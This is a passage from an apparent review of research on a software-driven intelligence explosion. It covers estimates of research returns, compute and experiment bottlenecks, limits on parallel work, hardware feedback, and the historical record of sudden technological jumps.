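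However, research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which gives a crude estimate of r far above 1. Progress in chips stayed steady because better chips did not do the work of chip designers. In the US economy, by contrast, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and productivity grew more slowly, so the same ratio is below 1.

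Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, so their figures cover equipment as well as people, and r for labour alone would be lower. Still, the two cases show that the main question remains open even if returns diminish everywhere. The answer depends on how steeply they diminish in AI software.

### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research input, and earlier estimates of efficiency gains as a measure of output. All three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests acceleration. The 90 percent intervals are much less conclusive:

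- Computer vision: 0.73 to 2.09
- Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward: 0.38 to 2.71
- Language models: 1.07 to 3.21

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill have reservations about the data behind all three intervals. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, a design element from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. If those other fields grew more slowly, counting them would raise r. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per subfield, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

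Better data exist for computer chess, where ratings record the strength of programs year by year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for chess at about 0.83, below the threshold of 1, but finds only weak evidence that research effort drove the progress at all. For SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, the paper's 90 percent interval for r runs from 1.28 to 6.90. Software fields therefore differ, and chess may be a poor guide to AI research in general.

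Rising computing power probably makes the AI estimates too high. Developers' computing power grew as their software improved, and some software improvements help only on large machines. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs when developers train it with a lot of computing power, but only slightly when they use little. Crediting all of these gains to research effort would overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware, as in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

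The bias could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Counting only that remaining factor would put r at about 0.1. This estimate is too low, because a developer who stopped buying chips would still own very large machines and could keep finding methods that work well at that size. The developer would, however, lose the gains from reaching each new scale for the first time.

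Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training or better software for using tools. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If AI systems become better researchers as well as more numerous, the effective workforce could grow faster than A.

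A larger problem is that the standard model does not separately account for the computing power used in experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one simple way of including it would cut r to a third of its value, putting it below 1 in all three subfields.

### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

To show what the central estimates would imply, Chan and colleagues average them across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total is:

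4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

If r is instead 0.727, the low end of the interval for computer vision, and β stays at 1.01, then λ is about 0.73 and each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the last. The table compares both cases to steady growth, in months from full automation.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39: length (total) | r = 1: length (total) | r = 0.727: length (total) |
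| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) |
| 3rd | 2.6 (10.6) | 4.5 (13.5) | 6.6 (16.5) |
| 6th | 1.2 (15.2) | 4.5 (27.0) | 11.7 (45.9) |
| 9th | 0.5 (17.3) | 4.5 (40.5) | 20.8 (98.0) |

Nine doublings take less than a year and a half in one case and more than eight years in the other. The interval for computer vision only just includes the lower value of r, but the interval for reinforcement learning extends well beyond both values. We therefore cannot tell from the historical data which case to expect.

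The seventeen months also depend on how the estimate of r splits into λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

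The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at the recent pace of progress and leaves out any immediate boost from automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a person a working day. That would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's do.

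No one knows how much faster such a workforce would be, but even a modest boost matters when r is below 1. Suppose automation made progress ten times faster overnight, and r was 0.727. The speed-up would fade with every doubling and be gone after twelve, but those twelve doublings would take only 19 months, instead of 54 at the old pace. So an r below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a temporary burst of much faster progress. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that r mainly determines what happens in the long run.

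These models also bear on concentration, because acceleration widens the gap between competitors. Suppose two developers follow the path with r at 1.39, one three months behind the other. At month 3, the leader's software is about one and a half times as good as its rival's. By month 17 it is about ten times as good, although the lag is still three months. The gap widens this way only if the rival cannot copy the leader's methods.

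### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The standard model treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. In his model, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

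Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, as population growth enlarges the human one. But if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the AI workforce does not grow, and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Each condition has its own version of r. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that the computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Together, these rates put r for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and estimates how much research work each doubling of that length automates. This gives an r of 3.45, well above the threshold. Either condition could still fail,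 because the 95 percent intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, both include values below 1.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs at random. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

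Tadepalli may overestimate returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that this kind of division probably overstates returns substantially in computer chess. Because Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, a small correction would change the answer. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. However, it treats an AI's superhuman judgement about research directions as only a gain in efficiency, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by that judgement.

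The model changes what a threshold would mean, because progress in it can accelerate without limit even though AI never automates the last research task. The acceleration depends on how fast the human share shrinks. This supports expecting a gradual transition rather than a sudden change at full automation, but it does not lower the eventual speed of progress.

A METR research note (2026), by researchers who worked on another set of models with seven economists, is similarly inconclusive. It considers the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and calls its own choice of numbers "very loose". It lists several reasons why an acceleration could fizzle out, finds none of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid one cannot be ruled out.

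### Why the singularity needs ever shorter rounds

When r is above 1, software quality in the standard equation becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity or vertical asymptote. In the seventeen-month example, the twentieth doubling takes about nineteen hours, and quality becomes infinite in month 19. No real process can do this, and few if any researchers in the field expect it to happen literally. Ho and Whitfill trace part of the problem to the equation's lack of any limit on parallel work. Even infinitely many researchers as capable as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

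Toby Ord objects that the equation assumes every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, self-improvement comes in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room each time. Those steps are too short to matter, whereas a step in AI can last months.

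Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions contains a theorem about it, of which the need for shorter generations is only one part. Growth that proceeds in rounds reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the rounds, added together, exceed every limit.

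Ord calls the first one the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. It requires the rounds to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Chalmers's speed explosion meets it, since its rounds add up to four years. Rounds that shrink more slowly may fail it, even if they eventually become shorter than a second.

Ord gives one example with a singularity and one without. In the one without, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes four. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so there is no singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 after the first three rounds, and after the fourth, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits.

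In the other example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so this process does have a singularity. But if the first round again takes a year, the singularity is about a century away, and after fifty years A has risen only from 1 to about 70.

The process without a singularity is the more alarming of the two. Whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the process is over the next few years, and a proof that growth cannot be infinite offers little reassurance.

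Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time. Doubling time falls if rounds get shorter, but also if each round achieves more. For example, a three-month round that multiplies quality by eight has a doubling time of one month. If each round achieves more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes three months. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but there is no singularity.

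### Training runs and the shortest possible round

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model stays the same. A better method for a model's main training run takes months to develop and apply, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

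Training is the most important of these delays for software. Chan and colleagues say that the largest runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. They mention that developers can get around the problem by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training more efficient so that a shorter run reaches the same level of ability. It is unclear how much either can reduce the delay.

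Suppose the seventeen-month example included a fixed delay, so that the automated researchers improved only once every three months, when a new model replaced the old one, and everything else stayed the same. Software quality would then take about 27 months instead of 17 to reach the level that goes with a tenfold speed-up. There would be no singularity in month 19, but growth would still accelerate. The ninth three-month round would multiply quality by about three and a half, the tenth by about five and the eleventh by more than eight.

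On this evidence, training time slows self-improvement, but not by much if r is well above 1. It would matter more if r were close to 1, because the gains would then hardly grow from one round to the next.

Ord does not expect the gains per round to keep growing. In the course he finds plausible, growth is at first exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally the improvements run out and the curve levels off.

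Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity in any realistic account of self-improvement, but it still allows acceleration. The second phase is an acceleration by definition, and the exponential growth that follows it could be extremely fast. If rounds shrank to a minimum of one month and each one doubled software quality, quality would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord says that self-improvement could be dangerous even without changing the shape of the curve. If it only made research ten times faster, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

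Because the conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole future of the process, no stretch of data can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes later. In the standard model, a growth rate that keeps rising is a sign of a coming singularity, but this is not true of every equation. If a measure of ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never reach a vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

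A measure can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them grows, and it becomes infinite when the system makes none. Ord applies this to METR's task lengths, which Tadepalli uses for the capability half of his model. An infinite task length would mean the system was perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

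### Ceilings

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1, ending the explosion, because software cannot become more efficient than physics and the theory of computation allow. A sceptic could accept the whole account of acceleration and still expect it to end early.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that after full automation, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its effective limits. The combined effect of better software and more computing power in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Even the low end is a millionfold gain, or about twenty doublings, compared with nine in the seventeen-month example.

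If the ceiling is anywhere in this range, it would come too late to prevent a large acceleration, but it would limit how far the acceleration could go, which matters for claims about what a superintelligence could do. Ord lists several points at which an explosion could stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing. The training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, such as skills that people cannot easily put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord observes that people often assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then reason about a system that knows everything.

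A weakness in the system that started the explosion might also stall it before it reaches any of these limits. A developer might then get a short burst of progress, even though a different starting system might have gone much further. Ord therefore doubts that all intelligence explosions would have to end at the same level. The ceiling is as uncertain as r, since Forethought's range for it spans a factor of ten billion.

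## Compute, experiments and human work as bottlenecks

In the standard model, better software provides more automated researchers, which speeds up progress. Suppose a company replaces its thousand human researchers with a million automated ones of equal skill. It can now do a thousand times as much thinking, but it has the same data centres and can run no more large experiments than before. Research might become a thousand times faster or hardly faster at all, depending on how much the extra thinking achieves by itself. This mismatch could arise quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

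These bottlenecks mainly affect acceleration. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. The report also describes a pilot study in which forecasters considered a future where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They gave only an 18 percent chance that six years of progress would then happen in two.

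*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a simulation to isolate the effect of waiting for results. An agent picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. More intelligent agents choose better, but every test takes the same time. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent that always picks a productive one is about five times as fast as an agent that does so deliberately a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. However rare productive hypotheses become, the first agent can never be more than ten times as fast. When each test took a hundred times as long, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

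The cap exists because nobody in the set-up can run tests in parallel or invent a quicker one. It also depends on how often human researchers pick productive ideas today. If they did so only one time in a thousand, the cap would be a thousandfold.

### Replacing computing power with thought

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a bakery has one oven per baker, and wages then double while the price of ovens stays the same. If the bakery keeps one oven per baker, σ is 0. If it moves to two ovens per baker, σ is 1, and if it moves to four, σ is 2.

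When the same number is below 1, bakers and ovens are complements, so hiring more bakers for the same ovens raises output only up to a limit. Above 1, they are substitutes and output has no such limit. The table uses the usual formula to show how many times faster research becomes, with computing power held fixed, equal weight on computing and labour, and no allowance for duplicated work.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
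| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 |

The company with a million automated researchers is in the middle column. Its research becomes twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and 266 times as fast if σ is 2. The limits on the speedup depend on the weights. If computing power had a weight of a tenth, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be tenfold instead of twofold.

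### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The more easily computing can replace labour, the more a company should shift towards computing when its relative price falls, so the size of that shift gives an estimate of σ.

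Their basic version treats staff and raw computing power as the two inputs to research. It gives a σ of 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of computing, research computing per employee rises about sixfold. If that is right, a shortage of computing power does not block an explosion, and the only remaining condition is the standard model's requirement that r be above 1.

Their other version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not respond by using more people and fewer experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress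 unless the number of experiments also rises.

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires each discovery to make the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human team of constant size would speed up even without automation. An explosion therefore remains possible under one version but is nearly ruled out under the other.

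The two versions differ in which experiments they assume are useful. Suppose a company's computing power and the size of its leading models have both grown a hundredfold in a few years. The company can now run a hundred times as many experiments at the old size, but no more than before at the size of its leading models. The extra computing power therefore helps a great deal if small experiments are still informative, but not at all if only experiments near the size of the leading models are.

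Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing directly, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second version most, as they acknowledge, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

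When Whitfill and Wu checked their results using only data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. For DeepMind alone, they were 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make labour and computing complements even in the basic version.

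An intelligence explosion would also take companies far outside the range of these data. Computing power per employee kept rising from 2014 to 2024, whereas computing power per researcher would keep falling during an explosion on fixed hardware. A σ estimated from 2014 to 2024 may therefore not hold during an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power needed to run automated researchers, to run experiments and to train new models, and treats a shortage of any of these as a possible bottleneck. If a developer's hardware is fixed, using more chips to run automated researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

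If limited computing power holds back AI research, progress will accelerate more slowly, but one developer is not necessarily less likely to dominate. Rivals can sometimes copy an algorithm within weeks, while a large data centre takes much longer to build. The developer with the most chips might therefore be harder to catch than one that leads because of better algorithms.

### Ways around the shortage of experiments

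The most promising reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. They already do this with scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size and training. If results at a thousandth of the frontier's size carried over reliably, the same computing power would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed advantage like this does not affect whether an explosion happens; for that, extrapolation would have to keep improving. Still, even a single large gain would matter. If automated researchers learned to use experiments a hundred times smaller than people need, they could run a hundred times as many.

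Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and think further research could plausibly improve it. They also warn that small-scale experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models. The transformer, for example, shows most of its advantage only at large scale. No one has established how common such cases are.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets a company reach last year's performance with a tenth of the computing power, so it can repeat last year's experiments ten times as often. But the company will probably use the gain to train better leading models. If experiments have to keep up with those models to be useful, the company can't run more of them than before. This reply to the bottleneck argument therefore works only if experiments below the frontier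 remain useful, which is already in dispute.

Some ideas need hardly any experiments. If new code produces the same output as the old code in less time, a short test can confirm the improvement. Automated researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully, or choose approaches that need less computing power. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithmic improvements and reduced the training time of language models by 1 percent. AI can therefore contribute such savings, but 1 percent is far less than a doubling. Chan and colleagues list progress without experiments as one way around the bottleneck, but do not estimate how much such progress is possible.

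### Tasks that only people can do

AI will do part of research long before it can do all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the effect on any field depends largely on what share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Tadepalli proves exactly how far the tasks that still need people limit research in his model. Let L be the human workforce and α (alpha) the share of tasks that AI can do. Then, even with unlimited computing power:

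Research capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. It is between 0 and 1 and may differ from the σ for labour and computing power.

The limit combines two effects. First, when AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks, all the people can move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. That alone allows research capacity to rise tenfold. Second, abundant AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work on the rest. For instance, flawless code and thorough analysis might let a human research director reach a good decision with less effort. At σ = 0.2, this second effect multiplies capacity by about another 1.8, which gives a limit of about 18 human workforces. At σ = 0.5, it multiplies capacity by another ten, and the limit is 100.

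The table gives the limit for other shares, in multiples of the human workforce. The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for σ.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 320 | 10,000 | 130,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 5,600 | 1,000,000 | 49,000,000 |

Sceptics can point to the upper rows. With half of the tasks automated, no amount of computing power makes the workforce more than about six times as productive in any column. Even at 90 percent, the limit is modest if tasks depend heavily on one another, so a company could have AI do nine-tenths of its research work and still be far from an explosion.

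People who expect a fast takeoff can point to the lower rows, where going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from 18 to 320 at σ = 0.2 and from 100 to 10,000 at σ = 0.5. The limit doesn't suddenly jump at any particular percentage. At σ = 0.5, every halving of the human share quadruples it, whether the share falls from 40 percent to 20 or from 2 percent to 1. Steady progress in automation could therefore bring years of modest speed-ups followed by a very large one, which might look like a jump from outside.

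These figures are upper limits, and actual capacity also depends on the number of automated researchers. Suppose the company keeps its thousand human researchers and adds a million automated ones, and σ is 0.5. In Tadepalli's model, its research capacity would be about 93 times that of the humans alone at 90 percent automation, and about 930 times at 99 percent. So adding a thousand times as many researchers increases capacity almost a thousandfold only when people have very little left to do. If σ were 0.2, the multiples would be 18 and about 315.

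The time it would take to go from 90 to 99 percent automation is uncertain. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The step would then take about two and a half doublings, or eleven months at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that pace to software, so on fixed hardware the step would take closer to two years, not counting any acceleration.

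The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that nothing else affects a task's difficulty. But some short tasks, such as deciding what a project is for when its goals are ambiguous, may be hard to automate for other reasons. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress. Tadepalli also borrows the value of σ, 0.61, from a model of AI automation in the economy, and similar models base their values on how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies.

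The bound also matters for control. While some tasks still need people, those people can slow or stop the process. But each of them also holds up a huge amount of automated work, so the developer has the most to gain from automating their tasks when they are the last humans involved.

### How many researchers can work at once

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, but Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that a million automated researchers would get a million times as much done as one. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of everything, but making the same discovery twice is hardly more useful than making it once. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

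The standard model sets no limit on parallel work, as Ho and Whitfill also point out. Trammell (2026) adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

One reason for a limit is that many steps have to happen in order. If a project has ten week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes ten weeks. A company could start later experiments early by guessing the earlier results, but with ten possible results at each step, covering every sequence of results would take more than a billion experiments. Faster chips would shorten each step, but more chips would only let the company run more projects at once.

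The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. AI systems have large advantages here because new copies can start with everything existing copies have learned, and can share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects automating research to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. He thinks there would still be a limit, and that raising it is itself a research problem.

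He calls the tools and methods that raise this limit parallelization technology. An example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how fast it improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard model's conclusions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
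- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. He shows that the usual estimates leave out something important, but not that the omission is large. He believes that parallelization technology usually kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly, and that its future rate of improvement has barely been studied.

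Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Individual AI systems may become better researchers much faster than people can, which would speed up progress even without more of them. They presumably will not leave to found competing companies. They think too much alike now, but developers may be able to make a team of them more varied than any human team.

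He proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could then measure the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

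### Feedback between software and hardware

Most of these bottlenecks are tightest when the supply of computing power is fixed. Over several years the supply would not stay fixed, because AI could also help to design and pay for better chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. They find two kinds of feedback. Software and hardware advances each help research on the other, and a richer economy can spend more on both.

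Such feedback can produce an explosion even if no single field could do so alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling research effort leads to 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Each number is below 1, so progress in either field would slow down if it relied only on its own improvements. But an automated workforce grows with both, so each doubling of research effort produces 1.3 doublings of the workforce, and progress accelerates.

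In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column for a general audience, the same economists say growth becomes explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

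This is a good answer to the claim that limited hardware must stop the acceleration for good, but it is weaker support for a takeover within months. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas developers can use better software almost immediately. The figure of six years to a singularity also comes from a model in which growth can become infinite, and physical delays would matter most near the end, when the model predicts the fastest growth.

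More hardware may not relieve the shortage of experiments either. If a company gets ten times as many chips but also uses ten times as much compute to train each leading model, it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. To run more, it would have to keep its models smaller than its chips allow or give research a larger share of the chips.

### Limits on data

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced the dependence on human-made data by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

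AI research is well suited to the same method, because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. So a lack of human text may not stop AI from improving at the work that drives an intelligence explosion. In fields like biology, the answers have to come from observations of the world, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. An AI system could be far better than any person at designing its successor and still have to wait for laboratory tests to learn whether a drug works.

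## The record of sudden jumps in technology and in AI

Most people look to history to judge whether AI is likely to leap above its trend, but each side can easily pick examples that suit it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis". One side cites the atomic bomb, which could destroy a city as soon as it existed, and the other cites the computer, which took decades of piecemeal invention to become useful. Yudkowsky's favourite examples include Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano prefers ships, chess engines and the world economy.

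### Jumps in 38 technologies

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, tried to count sudden jumps in technology instead of relying on analogies. Between 2015 and 2019, its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. The suggestions came from friends and readers, people hoping for a bounty, and Google Images searches for steep graphs. The researchers then looked for historical data on measures of progress, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends.

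In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts measured a jump by extending the earlier trend and calculating how many more years it would have taken to reach the new record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted every jump of more than ten years and classed those of more than 100 as large. It also judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

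*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that produced a large, clear jump and 53 that produced smaller or less clear ones. Twelve of the 38 trends studied had at least one large, clear jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace had expected fewer of them, but does not call them common.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts (2015, last updated 2021) estimates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. However, nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

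The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ships had been getting slightly faster for eighty years. Planes were improving much more quickly, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. By the time a plane could make the crossing, it was around four times as fast as the best liner, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, and that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. AI could produce similar jumps if it improves steadily at a job for years but is of little use until it can do the whole job unaided.

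These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts says its set of trends is probably heavily skewed towards jumps, and treats the results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Critics of the threshold can cite both results, but they are weaker evidence than they sound, because the jumps are measured in years of progress and ten years is an enormous amount of progress in a fast-moving field. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, a ten-year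 jump would multiply it by about a trillion. At that rate, a leap from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working year needs only eleven doublings, or less than three years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it.

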